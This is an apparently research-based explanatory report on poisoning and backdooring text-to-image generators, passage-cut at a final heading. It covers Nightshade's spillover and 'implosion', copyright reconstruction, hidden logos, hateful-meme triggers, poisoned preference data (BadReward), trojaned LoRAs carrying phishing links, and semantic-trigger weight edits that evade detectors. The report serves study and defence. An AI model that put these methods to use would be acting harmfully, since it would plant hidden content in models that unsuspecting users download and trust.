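One pseudonymous blog post, *Glaze and the Effectiveness of Anti-AI Methods for Diffusion Models*, reports that Nightshade pictures did not harm the results when used to train LoRAs. A LoRA is a small set of extra weights that adapts a generator to a new style or character while the original weights stay fixed. Many hobbyists use LoRAs because they are quick to train and easy to share.

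The post is weak evidence against the published results, partly because it describes the attack wrongly. It claims that Nightshade tries to make a captioning model write the wrong caption, but Nightshade relies on the caption being right. The test also differed from the original ones, because imitating a style takes few pictures, while Shan and colleagues' main results are for 50 or more poisoned samples. Still, many people use LoRAs to copy an artist, so a failure on LoRAs would matter even if Nightshade works on full models. *Customization under Fire* (2026), a study of poisoned LoRAs, includes Nightshade among the seven attacks it uses for comparison.

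The generators tested in these studies are also older than the ones people now use. The newest is FLUX, from August 2024, which Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues tested with false captions rather than with Nightshade. A false caption should affect almost any generator that learns from pairs of pictures and text, if data cleaning doesn't remove it. Nightshade's small changes depend much more on the image encoder, so success on SDXL is limited evidence that they would work on a generator from 2025 or 2026.

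## Why does poisoning one concept damage others?

A text-to-image generator processes every prompt with the same text encoder and cross-attention weights, so training it to draw cats for "dog" also changes what it draws for "puppy" and "husky." When attackers poison hundreds of words at once, the damage can reach almost every prompt.

### How a change to "dog" reaches "puppy"

In cross-attention, a matrix $V$ turns the embedding $e$ of a word into a value $Ve$, which influences what the network draws. Suppose a poisoned dog picture produces the gradient $g$ at this value. One training step with learning rate $\eta$ then changes $V$ by $-\eta\,g\,e^{\top}$. For another word with embedding $e'$, the value changes by

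$$-\eta\,g\,(e\cdot e')$$

If the two embeddings have the same length, the second word receives a share of the change equal to $\mathrm{sim}(e,e')$. A word with a similarity of 0.9 to "dog" gets 90% of the change, and one with a similarity of 0.2 gets 20%. These percentages are only illustrative, because a real generator has many such layers and trains for many steps. The damage should still shrink as words become less similar to the poisoned one.

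Shan and colleagues found that the damage was weaker for concepts farther from the poisoned one. They poisoned SDXL with 100 Nightshade samples per concept, which are pictures altered to resemble something else to the model. The attack succeeded 85% of the time on the poisoned concept and 76% on its nearest neighbors in the text encoder's embedding space. The rate was 69% for the next nearest concepts, up to a distance of 6, then 22% at distances of 6 to 9 and 5% beyond that. The 5% may include ordinary mistakes by the classifier that judged the generated pictures.

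Poisoning a style can also damage a model's imitation of an artist who works in that style. After the researchers poisoned "fantasy art" with 200 samples, the model no longer imitated the fantasy artist Michael Whelan correctly, although none of the poisoned samples mentioned his name. Its imitation of Van Gogh was unaffected. Chen and Zhu saw similar drift in concepts near the target when an attacker altered the text encoder directly, so poisoned training data isn't the only cause.

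### Side effects that expose an attacker

In 2023, Wu and colleagues tried to make harmless prompts produce unsafe images, and found that their attack also affected prompts they had not targeted. Assuming an attacker who controls the fine-tuning, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2 on 20 pictures resembling a chosen unsafe image, each captioned "a photo of a cat." The model then produced pictures resembling the unsafe image for prompts about dogs, trucks and airplanes too.

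The researchers measured how similarly the model represents two concepts by generating 100 pictures of each with the clean generator and averaging the similarity between the pictures' embeddings. Even cats and trucks, the least similar pair with cats as the target, scored 60%. The side effects weakened as this similarity fell, whether the target was cats or dogs.

The experiment covered only four concepts, so it is limited evidence for a general rule. Both the test prompts and the poisoned captions began with "a photo of a," and the fine-tuning set contained no clean pictures. The model may therefore have linked the unsafe image partly to that phrase, which would help explain why even its pictures of trucks changed.

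The phrase probably isn't the whole explanation, because pictures for ordinary COCO captions got worse too. Wu and colleagues measured this with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares a collection of generated pictures with a collection of real ones. An image classifier turns each picture into a list of features. If $\mu_r$ and $\Sigma_r$ are the mean and covariance of the real pictures' features, and $\mu_g$ and $\Sigma_g$ those of the generated pictures, then

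$$\mathrm{FID}=\|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

A lower FID is better, and zero means the two collections have the same mean and covariance. FID doesn't measure whether a picture matches its prompt. For one of the four unsafe images, the attack on "cat" raised FID from 40.4 to 91.9.

Such side effects make an attack harder to hide, because a company testing a downloaded model can notice that something is wrong from related prompts or a high FID, without guessing the poisoned prompt. Wu and colleagues reduced the side effects by adding one clean dog picture to the 20 poisoned ones. Prompts for dogs, trucks and airplanes then worked normally again, and FID fell to 49.4. Prompts for cats still produced pictures resembling the unsafe image, though slightly less closely.

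The spread helps an attacker who wants to disrupt the model. Users can't avoid the fault by typing "puppy" instead of "dog," and a developer has to repair the model's output for a whole group of related words.

### From two attacks to hundreds

Several attacks can work in the same model. Shan and colleagues made one model draw cats for "dog" and use an impressionist style for "fantasy art." When a prompt included both terms, both changes appeared in the same picture.

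With many more attacks, the model stopped working properly even for ordinary prompts. The researchers poisoned up to 500 concepts in SDXL with 100 samples each, and tested the models on 20,000 COCO captions. They measured FID and an alignment score, which is the average CLIP similarity between each picture and its prompt. A higher alignment score is better.

| Poisoned concepts | Alignment score | FID |
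|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 15.0 |
| 100 | 0.27 | 28.5 |
| 250 | 0.24 | 39.6 |
| 500 | 0.21 | 47.4 |

The fall from 0.33 to 0.24 is larger than it looks, because CLIP similarities vary little. In a clean Stable Diffusion 1.5 model, Ding and colleagues measured an average of 0.273 with a standard deviation of 0.028. FID values are hard to compare between studies. Wu and colleagues' clean model had a slightly higher FID than Shan and colleagues' model with 250 poisoned concepts, partly because Wu and colleagues used 2,000 captions instead of 20,000. FID tends to be higher with fewer pictures.

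Ding and colleagues call this general failure implosion. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 50,000 pairs, with 40 poisoned samples for each of 100 to 500 common nouns. As they poisoned more concepts, pictures of a seashell and a balloon became incoherent, although neither word had been poisoned. The cross-attention maps for these words turned into scattered noise, whereas an attack on one concept had produced a clear outline of the wrong object.

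### Training as a matching problem

Ding and colleagues explain implosion by treating the generator's task as matching two graphs. The points are text embeddings in the first graph and image embeddings in the second, and the connections represent how similar the points are. The model has to find a mapping from text to images that fits the training pairs, and similar texts should normally lead to similar images.

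They measure how hard this is with a quantity called alignment difficulty. For $N$ training pairs of images $x_i$ and captions $y_i$, it is

$$\mathrm{AD}=\frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_i d(x_i,y_i)+\frac{1-\lambda}{N^2}\sum_{i,k}\left|d_{\text{img}}(x_i,x_k)-d_{\text{txt}}(y_i,y_k)\right|$$

The distances $d$, $d_{\text{img}}$ and $d_{\text{txt}}$ come from CLIP embeddings, and $\lambda$ is 0.8. The first part is large when images don't match their captions. The second is large when similar captions have dissimilar images, or the reverse. Suppose the captions "a dog" and "a puppy" are 0.1 apart. If their pictures are also 0.1 apart, this pair adds nothing to the second sum. If poisoning matches one caption with a picture of a cat and the other with a picture of a car, and those pictures are 0.9 apart, the pair adds 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

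Poisoning a single concept barely changes the total. Poisoning 1% of the data can raise the first part by at most about $0.8\times0.01=0.008$ and has a negligible effect on the second. The model can therefore learn the false association about as easily as a true one, and other concepts stay mostly intact.

Ding and colleagues proved that alignment difficulty can increase with the number of poisoned concepts when each has the same number of poisoned samples. Their proof assumes that clean concepts are well separated, and shows only that some arrangement of the poison has this effect. They conjecture that implosion occurs when, beyond some level of difficulty, the model can no longer fit the contradictory pairs and learns a weighted average of them, which doesn't look like anything recognizable. They can't say what that level is.

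An ideal diffusion model would sometimes draw a dog and sometimes a cat, not an average of the two, so the conjecture depends on real models and training falling short of that ideal.

### Is it the number of concepts or the amount of poison?

The next table shows Ding and colleagues' results for concepts they did not poison. They counted a picture as accurate if its CLIP similarity to the prompt exceeded 0.236, a threshold that 90% of a clean model's pictures pass. The altered pictures are Nightshade's clean-label poison.

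| Poisoned concepts | Share of data | AD, false captions | Accuracy, false captions | AD, altered pictures | Accuracy, altered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.441 | 90.0% | 0.441 | 90.0% |
| 100 | 8% | 0.470 | 65.6% | 0.446 | 71.7% |
| 250 | 20% | 0.515 | 43.5% | 0.453 | 62.5% |
| 500 | 40% | 0.592 | 34.0% | 0.465 | 54.8% |

Accuracy falls as alignment difficulty rises within each kind of poison, but this relationship does not hold across the two kinds. Altered pictures for 500 concepts gave a lower alignment difficulty than false captions for 100 concepts, but did more damage. This is probably because CLIP still recognizes an altered dog picture as a dog, while the generator trains on features closer to a cat's. If so, the difficulty measured with CLIP would understate how contradictory the data is for the generator.

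With false captions, the first part of the formula, before weighting, rose by 0.037 when 8% of the data was poisoned, 0.094 at 20% and 0.189 at 40%. These increases are almost exactly proportional to the poisoned share, so the measure mostly reflects how much of the data is poisoned. The second part, which should capture conflicts between related concepts, fell slightly.

These experiments therefore can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned concepts from the effect of the amount of poison. Shan and colleagues' test has the same problem. If they used 100,000 pairs, as in their main experiments, 250 attacks with 100 samples each would make up a quarter of the data. A direct test would spread the same 20,000 poisoned pairs over 50 concepts in one model and 500 in another.

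A smaller experiment suggests that the amount of poisoned data isn't the only factor. Ding and colleagues trained generators from scratch on CIFAR-10, which has only ten categories. When eight categories were poisoned, about 32% of the data was false, yet the model still drew the other two correctly 87% of the time. They suggest that a model can learn even contradictory associations when there are so few of them. But when only two categories were poisoned, accuracy on the clean ones was lower, at 62%, so these results are erratic.

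Ordinary bleed-through might also explain some of the implosion. Ding and colleagues use Nightshade's cutoff distance of 4.8 for related words, but Shan and colleagues' attack still succeeded 22% of the time at distances of 6 to 9. When attackers poison 500 common nouns, a word such as "seashell" could be moderately close to many of them, and small effects in different directions could add up to noise. This explanation is compatible with the matching account, but it doesn't require a level of difficulty at which the model suddenly fails.

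Implosion also occurred in training from scratch on 150,000 pairs, where accuracy on unpoisoned concepts fell from 76.2% to 51.6% when 500 concepts were poisoned. The lowest poisoning rate in Ding and colleagues' main experiments was 8%, which would be 9.6 million of the 120 million pairs they report for LAION-Aesthetic. An attacker is much more likely to reach that share in a small fine-tuning set. Fine-tuning one imploded model on 30,000 clean pairs raised its accuracy only from 57% to 73%, so Ding and colleagues recommend going back to a copy saved before the attack.

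### Can a model hold 500 false associations without collapsing?

*Awakening the Hydra* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents Hydra, a method meant to plant many backdoors without causing implosion. The attacker controls the fine-tuning and can change both the text encoder and the denoising network. Each backdoor has a trigger word, so "dog" should still produce a dog unless the prompt contains the trigger. Hydra chooses triggers that interfere little with other concepts and trains the text encoder to keep them apart.

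Eight simulated attackers modified Stable Diffusion 1.5 one after another, planting 500 associations in total. The table shows results on LAION prompts, evaluated with CLIP. EvilEdit is an older attack that edits cross-attention weights directly.

| Model | Attack success | Accuracy on clean prompts | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | | 95.9% | 18.7 |
| Hydra | 95.1% | 93.4% | 20.1 |
| Nightshade | 90.8% | 56.7% | 21.6 |
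| EvilEdit | 19.3% | 18.6% | 80.9 |

A generator can therefore learn many false associations without being ruined. This fits the idea that implosion comes from contradictory training. With Hydra, the model can learn one picture for "dog" and another for "dog" with a trigger, whereas Nightshade gives it conflicting pictures for the same word.

A test with 50 associations supports the same idea. When Wang and colleagues replaced the chosen triggers with random ones but kept the rest of the training, accuracy on clean prompts fell from 93.9% to 25.0%. When they kept the chosen triggers but used ordinary fine-tuning, it fell to 81.7%. The full method also worked on SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5, with about 90% attack success and 90% to 92% accuracy.

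However, the support for Ding and colleagues' theory is indirect, because Wang and colleagues don't report alignment difficulty. Hydra's triggers bring each caption closer to the false picture, which should lower the difficulty. But Hydra also changes the text encoder, which Ding and colleagues kept fixed, so either change could have prevented the collapse.

The Nightshade result also looks different from the original implosion. The poisoned model's FID stayed close to the clean model's even with 500 concepts, while Shan and colleagues saw FID triple. The generator in the newer test apparently still drew realistic pictures, but often of the wrong thing. Since Nightshade normally needs no trigger, some of that loss of accuracy may be the attack's intended effect on the poisoned words.

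## Can poisoning make a generator emit copyrighted, unsafe or promotional images?

Poisoning can make a generator emit all three kinds of image, though nearly all the evidence comes from fine-tuning on small datasets. Researchers have made generators reproduce a protected picture, draw a company's logo, produce hateful caricatures and change the traits of the people they depict, while the generators still responded normally to most other prompts. Some of these attacks only add images to a dataset, but others require the attacker to run the fine-tuning or publish altered weights, and those are little evidence of what poisoned data could do alone.

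### Reassembling a protected picture

*The Stronger the Diffusion Model, the Easier the Backdoor* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) presents SilentBadDiffusion, an attack that makes a generator reproduce a copyrighted picture even when the training data never contained that picture. The attacker owns the copyright and wants grounds to sue the company that trained the generator.

Software first divides the picture into about five elements and gives each a short phrase, such as "red eyes" or "smiling face" for a cartoon creature. An image model then builds new pictures around each element, with captions that contain its phrase. One might put the red eyes on a different creature. Every caption matches its picture, and none of the pictures looks much like the original. But a generator trained on them learns a very specific meaning for each phrase, and a prompt that lists all the phrases can make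 it combine the elements again in one image.

The attack has to meet two conditions. Let $F$ be the similarity score from SSCD, a network trained to recognize copied images. For a protected picture $x^t$, a trigger prompt $y^t$, a poisoned generator $\tilde M$ and a set of poisoned pictures $P$, the conditions are

$$F(\tilde M(y^t),x^t)>0.5\qquad\text{and}\qquad\max_{x\in P}F(x,x^t)<\tau$$

The first makes the output count as a copy. The second keeps the poison from resembling the protected picture, and $\tau$ is at most the score of the most similar clean picture. In a set of Pokémon pictures, the closest clean picture scored 0.49 on average and the closest poisoned one 0.44. A search for near-copies would find, on average, about 17 clean pictures before the first poisoned one.

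Wang and colleagues use two measures of success. The copyright infringement rate is the share of 100 pictures, generated from the trigger prompt with different random seeds, that score above 0.5. The first-attack epoch is the first pass through the training data after which at least one of nine generated pictures scores that high. "Infringement" here means a high score, which a court might not accept as proof of copying. A pair of pictures from Getty Images' lawsuit against Stability AI scored 0.47, just below the researchers' threshold. On Pokémon, though, ordinary pictures come close to 0.5, so some of the "copies" may reflect little more than a shared style.

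Stable Diffusion 1.4 was fine-tuned separately for each of 20 protected pictures in two settings. In one, the protected picture and the 842 clean ones were all Pokémon. In the other, the protected picture came from a collection generated with Midjourney, and the 3,000 clean pictures came from LAION.

| Share poisoned | Infringement rate, Pokémon | First-attack epoch, Pokémon | Infringement rate, Midjourney | First-attack epoch, Midjourney |
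|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.1% | 61 | 17.1% | 50 |
| 10% | 32.9% | 51 | 47.6% | 36 |
| 15% | 37.3% | 45 | 55.2% | 32 |

Even with 15% of the data poisoned, the first copy took more than 30 epochs to appear on average, so a developer who fine-tunes for only a few epochs might never see one.

The researchers then used larger clean sets from COYO-700M, with an average of 118 poisoned pictures per target. In separate tests, they reduced the number of poisoned pictures. The table combines both experiments, ordered by the share of pictures that were poisoned.

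| Clean pictures | Poisoned pictures | Share poisoned | Infringement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 118 | 2.34% | 25.2% |
| 10,000 | 118 | 1.19% | 15.7% |
| 10,000 | 59 | 0.60% | 6.9% |
| 30,000 | 118 | 0.40% | 4.6% |
| 10,000 | 36 | 0.36% | 3.7% |
| 60,000 | 118 | 0.20% | 1.1% |
| 10,000 | 6 | 0.06% | 0% |

The share of poisoned pictures predicts these results better than their number does. The attack did almost as well with 36 poisoned pictures among 10,000 as with 118 among 30,000, which is a similar share. In CLIP models trained from scratch, the number of poisoned pairs mattered more. This may be because SilentBadDiffusion uses ordinary phrases such as "smiling face", and a larger clean set contains more pictures that show their usual meaning.

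A rate of 1.1% could still be enough for a lawsuit, because the attacker can generate unlimited pictures and needs only one copy. If every protected picture had the same rate, 100 attempts would produce at least one copy about 68% of the time. But the average rate amounts to only about 23 copies among 2,000 generated pictures, and these may have come from just a few of the 20 targets. Increasing the clean pictures from 10,000 to 60,000 also cut the infringement rate fourteenfold, while the share of poisoned pictures fell only sixfold, so 118 poisoned pictures would probably have no effect in a dataset of billions.

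The attacker also has to control the captions, and buying expired domains doesn't give them that control. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that changing captions is harder than replacing pictures.

### A logo in every picture

If the same object appears in every training picture and no caption mentions it, a generator can learn to add it even when the prompt doesn't mention it. *Silent Branding Attack* showed this by fine-tuning SDXL on pictures of a toy in many places and styles, with captions that left the toy out. The model then drew the toy for prompts such as "a cozy campfire scene."

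Their attack uses a company's logo instead of the toy. Software takes pictures from an existing dataset, finds a place in each where a logo would look natural, such as the side of a backpack, and paints the logo there in the picture's style. The captions stay the same. The attacker then shares the altered dataset online for others to use in fine-tuning. Since the attacker publishes the whole dataset, they can poison as much of it as they like.

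The logo inclusion rate is the share of 100 generated pictures in which a detector finds the logo. None of the test prompts appeared in the training data or contained the word "logo." The table gives average rates for SDXL after fine-tuning on 3,000 Midjourney pictures. In the last two columns, the attacker also used a text trigger, either by adding "4K, high quality" only to the captions of the poisoned pictures or by putting the logo only in pictures of backpacks.

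| Share poisoned | No trigger | "4K, high quality" | "backpack" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | | 6.5% | 8.5% |
| 5% | | 45.5% | 48.5% |
| 10% | | 51.5% | 61.0% |
| 25% | 10.5% | 65.0% | 78.5% |
| 50% | 25.6% | | |
| 100% | 45.0% | | |

On a set of 78 tarot cards, the rates without a trigger were 14.3%, 21.3% and 39.7% at the same three shares.

Without a trigger, the logo appears about half as often in the generated pictures as in the training data. The captions don't indicate which pictures have the logo, so even a model that learned the data perfectly would draw it only as often as it appeared in that data. A logo in 0.01% of a web-scale dataset would therefore appear in about one generated picture in 10,000. This makes the attack without a trigger a danger mainly for people who download a ready-made dataset from a stranger.

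A trigger reduces the number of poisoned pictures needed, because they compete only with clean pictures that have the same words in their captions. With the trigger "4K, high quality," 150 poisoned pictures out of 3,000 worked as well as 3,000 without a trigger. Many people already add such phrases to their prompts, so they would activate the backdoor without knowing it.

The researchers showed participants 25 poisoned pictures mixed with 25 originals and warned them that some might be manipulated. Participants rarely flagged the blended logos but easily spotted pasted-on ones. GPT-4o rejected the poisoned pictures slightly more often than people did, but only about as often as it wrongly rejected originals. These results may overstate how well the attack escapes notice, because the researchers preferred visually busy pictures and dropped those where the logo repeatedly looked wrong.

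In a separate check, people who knew which logo to look for found it in 85% of the generated pictures that the detector had counted as containing it. If the detector missed no logos, the 45% rate in the table would be closer to 38%.

A second model also learned to draw the logo when the researchers fine-tuned it on pictures from a poisoned one. When the first model drew the logo in half of its pictures, the effect on the second was similar to that of fine-tuning on a dataset with half of its pictures poisoned. Fine-tuning on the poisoned data hardly affected how well pictures matched their prompts, with an average CLIP similarity of 0.313 compared with 0.314 for clean data.

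### Hateful images from ordinary prompts

In the attack by Wu and colleagues that also affected related prompts, the attacker controls the fine-tuning. The unsafe images were four hateful internet memes, including an antisemitic caricature and Pepe the Frog. The researchers trained for 40 epochs on 5, 10, 20 or 50 variants of one meme, all with the same harmless caption, such as "a photo of a cat." The attack worked with 20 pictures for every meme and with five for some. In the basic attack, all the fine-tuning data was poisoned.

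Wu and colleagues measured success by the average similarity between the generated pictures and the meme. With five poisoned pictures, the average was 77% for the caricature and 53% for Pepe. A clean model's pictures of cats are about 60% similar to its pictures of trucks, so 53% isn't evidence of resemblance. The researchers did not ask people, including members of the groups that the memes target, whether they recognized the hateful content.

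The attack needs fewer pictures if the prompt already suggests something like the meme. With five pictures of Pepe, using "cartoon frog" instead of "dog" in the prompt raised the similarity from 49% to 85%. An attacker who wants to reach a particular group may not be able to choose such a prompt, because the group has to be likely to use it. The prompt's exact wording matters less. After training with "a photo of a cat," the similarity to the caricature stayed between 80% and 82% when the prompt began with "an image of" or "a picture of" instead.

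Safety filters may miss hateful memes because a meme's meaning depends on how people use it. According to Wu and colleagues, Stable Diffusion's built-in safety checker treats Pepe the Frog as safe. Another classifier was more than 90% accurate on unsafe images in general but only 44% accurate on hateful memes.

Further fine-tuning didn't remove the backdoor either. After Wu and colleagues trained a poisoned model on ten pictures of a cartoon car, the original prompt still produced pictures with over 75% similarity to the caricature. This is a weak test, though, because the training was small and on an unrelated subject, so nothing in it corrected what the model had learned about cats.

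### Changing who appears in a picture

Other attacks change a trait that the prompt doesn't specify, for example by making every CEO bald. B², an earlier attack, does this by adding samples to the fine-tuning data. BadReward, the attack in *The Alignment Illusion*, instead poisons the human judgments that developers use to improve a generator after fine-tuning.

In this later stage, people compare two pictures for the same prompt $p$ and choose the better one. A reward model $r$ can learn to predict their choices by minimizing

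$$-\log\sigma\big(r(p,x_w)-r(p,x_l)\big)$$

where $x_w$ is the preferred picture, $x_l$ is the rejected one and $\sigma$ converts the difference into a probability. A method called GRPO then has the generator draw a group of pictures, scores them with $r$, and makes those with above-average scores more likely. Another method, DPO, needs no reward model. It trains the generator directly to make preferred pictures more likely and rejected ones less likely.

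*The Alignment Illusion* surveys 14 generators. None released before May 2025 reported using human preferences in this way, but all those with a public technical report released since August 2025 did.

In BadReward, an attacker submits pairs of pictures for people to judge. For a prompt about a CEO, one picture is a good portrait of a man with hair, and the other is visibly worse. The attacker has changed the good portrait's pixels by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, so that an image encoder gives it features close to those of a bald man. People choose the good portrait, and training then links the "bald" features with a high reward. Nightshade uses a similar trick, but in BadReward the caption is accurate and people judge honestly.

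In a small test, people preferred the altered picture in 92% of 120 pairs and flagged fewer than 1% as suspicious. The attacker has to get pairs into the judging process and know which encoder the developer uses.

The researchers poisoned 2% of the comparisons, and the clean set contained about 44,900 comparisons. The table shows how often the generated pictures contained the attacker's chosen feature, according to a majority vote of three AI models. The figures for B² come from the same study.

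| Word in the prompt → added feature | SDXL, clean | SDXL, B² | SDXL, BadReward with DPO | SDXL, BadReward with GRPO | SD 3.5, clean | SD 3.5, B² | SD 3.5, BadReward with DPO | SD 3.5, BadReward with GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "traffic accident" → blood | 3% | 53% | 52% | 61% | 5% | 86% | 41% | 93% |
| "attractive lady" → black skin | 2% | 63% | 88% | 52% | 2% | 92% | 88% | 68% |
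| "CEO" → bald | 5% | 80% | 54% | 63% | 9% | 77% | 92% | 65% |
| "fruit" → strawberry | 9% | 92% | 79% | 86% | 6% | 95% | 97% | 90% |
| "cat" → anime style | 4% | 58% | 83% | 53% | 0% | 63% | 16% | 2% |
| "old" → eyeglasses | 27% | 97% | 97% | 84% | 8% | 72% | 92% | 88% |

BadReward worked about equally well on the two generators. With DPO, it averaged 75% on SDXL and 71% on Stable Diffusion 3.5, and with GRPO it averaged 67% on both.

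The clear failure was anime cats on Stable Diffusion 3.5. The poisoned reward models preferred them in 88% to 91% of test pairs, but GRPO can only reinforce pictures that the generator already draws occasionally, and the clean generator drew no anime cats in 256 attempts. Suppose a group of four pictures has rewards of 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, and the last is an anime cat. Its reward is far above the average of 0.3, so training makes anime cats more likely. If none of the four is an anime cat, GRPO has no anime cat to reinforce.

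DPO reached only 16%, even though it doesn't depend on what the generator happens to draw. The researchers suggest that the style is too far from what Stable Diffusion 3.5 can naturally produce, but that can't be the whole explanation, because B² got the same generator to draw anime cats 63% of the time.

BadReward reports that its attack beat the best attack on fine-tuning data in 7 of 12 cases and tied in one. That count uses the better of DPO and GRPO in each case. Taken separately, they beat B² in only 8 of 24 comparisons.

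BadReward may have a different advantage because it acts later in training. It poisons the preference data, so it doesn't have to survive preference training as a backdoor planted during fine-tuning does. In one test, the researchers poisoned the fine-tuning data so that Stable Diffusion 3.5 drew Donald Trump for prompts about a joker. Training on clean preferences then gradually weakened the backdoor.

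Filtering the generated pictures helps only when the added feature is unsafe. The Q16 filter cut the share of accident pictures that both showed blood and got through from 62% to 4%, but it rejected three-quarters of all the pictures. Stable Diffusion's safety checker only reduced the share to 59%. Neither filter made much difference for the other five features, such as baldness and eyeglasses, because they aren't unsafe.

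### Are stronger models easier to attack?

Wang and colleagues argue that more capable generators are easier to poison, because SilentBadDiffusion needs a generator that can combine many elements in one picture. They compared five versions of Stable Diffusion with 10% of the data poisoned.

| Version | Infringement rate, Pokémon | Infringement rate, Midjourney |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 8.6% | 18.1% |
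| 1.2 | 13.4% | 32.5% |
| 1.3 | 31.0% | 44.6% |
| 1.4 | 32.9% | 47.6% |
| 1.5 | 31.4% | 45.5% |

The rate rises steadily up to version 1.4, as each version had more training than the one before. The rate for version 1.5 is slightly lower. Like version 1.3, version 1.5 continued from version 1.2, but it had more training. Wang and colleagues point to a separate evaluation in which version 1.5 was slightly weaker than 1.4, which would fit their argument. With only 20 protected pictures, the difference could also be due to chance.

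These five models share a design and differ mainly in how long they trained. Results from other generators don't show the same trend. When every training picture contained a logo, *Silent Branding Attack* reports inclusion rates on the Midjourney set of 28% for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 45% for SDXL and 24% for FLUX, the newest of the three. On the tarot cards, the rates were 45%, 40% and 34%, in the same order. The researchers warn against comparing these figures directly because the models differ in design and resolution. The hateful-image attack by Wu and colleagues worked about equally well on Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.0 and 2.1, with similarities of 82%, 81% and 80%.

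BadReward partly supports the claim. Excluding the anime cats, its average success rate was higher on Stable Diffusion 3.5 than on SDXL (82% vs. 74% for DPO, and 80% vs. 69% for GRPO). But Stable Diffusion 3.5 was much harder to attack on the anime cats. A generator's ability to draw what the attacker wants seems to matter more than its overall quality, although better generators can often draw more.

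### Poisoned style plug-ins

Many people customize a generator with LoRAs, small add-ons for styles and characters that they download from other users. In *Customization under Fire*, the attacker publishes a free LoRA that imitates a popular one but has a hidden function. The attacker supplies the weights, so the user never trains on poisoned data.

The PoisonLoRA attack has two forms. In the first, an ordinary word activates the hidden function. For example, a user who asks for a sports-related image in the LoRA's style gets one with a particular brand's logo. Another word might add a phishing link. In the second form, a secret password activates the function and makes the LoRA produce sexual or bloody images that the sharing platform prohibits.

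The researchers poisoned copies of popular LoRAs for a model based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and generated 500 pictures in each test. GPT-4o judged the results, and people rechecked the pictures it rejected. Success ranged from 91% to 96% for the logo, 86% to 98% for the phishing link, 85% to 99% for sexual images and 90% to 100% for bloody ones. Without the trigger, the unwanted content appeared in at most 6% of pictures.

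People often combine several LoRAs, which could dilute the attack. When the researchers merged a poisoned LoRA with a clean one at equal strength, the phishing link still appeared 97% of the time if the prompt named both styles. This fell to 73% when the clean LoRA had one and a half times the strength. Someone who publishes such a merged LoRA unknowingly passes on the hidden function. The researchers also uploaded poisoned LoRAs privately to the sharing platforms Civitai and Liblib, and neither flagged them. These platforms check preview pictures and look for reposted files, but they don't inspect the weights for hidden functions.

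When the researchers adapted Nightshade and other poisoning methods to LoRAs, none added the logo more than 7.4% of the time. This result doesn't show that poisoned data is harmless to people who train their own LoRAs, because the comparison used only 50 training samples, 10 of them poisoned, and Nightshade was not designed to add logos. *Silent Branding Attack* also trained LoRAs in its main tests on SDXL, and with 150 poisoned images and a text trigger, the logo appeared over 45% of the time.

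### A trigger made of meaning

Most backdoors in generators respond to a fixed word or character, which a defender might find by testing many candidates. In *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) instead use the meaning of a whole scene as the trigger, such as a cat chasing a butterfly in a garden. Any wording of that scene should produce the attacker's picture. SilentBadDiffusion is also triggered by ordinary language, but depends on particular phrases.

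The attacker edits a finished generator's weights directly and releases it for download. The edit changes the matrices that produce the keys and values in cross-attention. For an original matrix $W_0$ and its edited version $W$, the attacker minimizes

$$\|Wc_{\text{trigger}}-W_0c_{\text{target}}\|^2+\lambda\,\|Wc_{\text{part}}-W_0c_{\text{part}}\|^2$$

where each $c$ is an encoded text. The first term makes the trigger scene produce the keys and values of the attacker's prompt. The second keeps the normal behavior for fragments of the scene, such as "a cat" or "chasing a butterfly." The edit works for new wordings because the text encoder gives prompts with similar meanings similar encodings.

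Chen and colleagues used 11 wordings of the scene to make the edit and 100 others to test it. The attack succeeded every time on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 99.8% of the time on SDXL. Adding the second term reduced how often fragments of the scene activated the backdoor, from about 80% of the time to 3% on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 6% on SDXL.

Those averages hide frequent unintended activations by prompts that describe most of the scene. On SDXL, prompts without the subject activated the backdoor 38% of the time, and prompts without the setting did so 30% of the time. A user could therefore activate it by accident.

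The researchers tested four detectors that examine prompts as they arrive. These flagged 2% to 26% of the triggered prompts, not much different from the 5% to 19% they flagged with a clean model. Much of the backdoor's success at avoiding detection came from choosing a target picture with several objects. When the target had only one object, two of the detectors caught 98% to 100% of the triggered prompts. The backdoor still worked more than 90% of the time after fine-tuning on clean pictures. Removing half of the model's weights disabled the backdoor but also severely damaged normal pictures.

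### How the attacks compare

Every attack in the table starts from a generator that has finished its main training. The image datasets ranged from 5 to about 60,000 pictures, so the shares can't be applied to training from scratch on hundreds of millions of pictures. In the last two attacks, the victim doesn't train on any poisoned data.

| Source | Goal | Point of entry | Share poisoned | Trigger |
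|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Copy a protected picture | Fine-tuning pictures and captions | 0.2% to 15% | A prompt that lists the picture's elements |
| *Silent Branding Attack* | Show a logo | Pictures in a shared dataset | 25% to 100% | None |
| *Silent Branding Attack* | Show a logo | Pictures in a shared dataset, with added caption text in one version | 1% to 25% | "4K, high quality" or "backpack" |
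| Wu and colleagues | Produce a hateful image | Fine-tuning that the attacker runs | 100% (5 to 50 pictures) in the basic attack | An ordinary prompt |
| B², as tested in *The Alignment Illusion* | Change a trait, object or style | Fine-tuning data | 2% | An ordinary word |
| BadReward, in *The Alignment Illusion* | Change a trait, object or style | Human preference data | 2% | An ordinary word |
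| *Customization under Fire* | Add logos, phishing links or prohibited images | Weights of a downloaded LoRA | Not applicable | An ordinary word or a secret password |
| Chen and colleagues | Draw the attacker's scene | Weights of a downloaded generator | Not applicable | The meaning of a whole scene |

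## Do poisoned images survive filtering, recaptioning and purification?

A developer's data pipeline may discard a poisoned image from the web, give it a new caption or clean up its pixels before a generator trains on it. Nightshade's poisoned images mostly survived the filters and recaptioning that its creators tried. However, LightShed, a detector trained to recognize such images, finds nearly all of them.

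### What the filters catch

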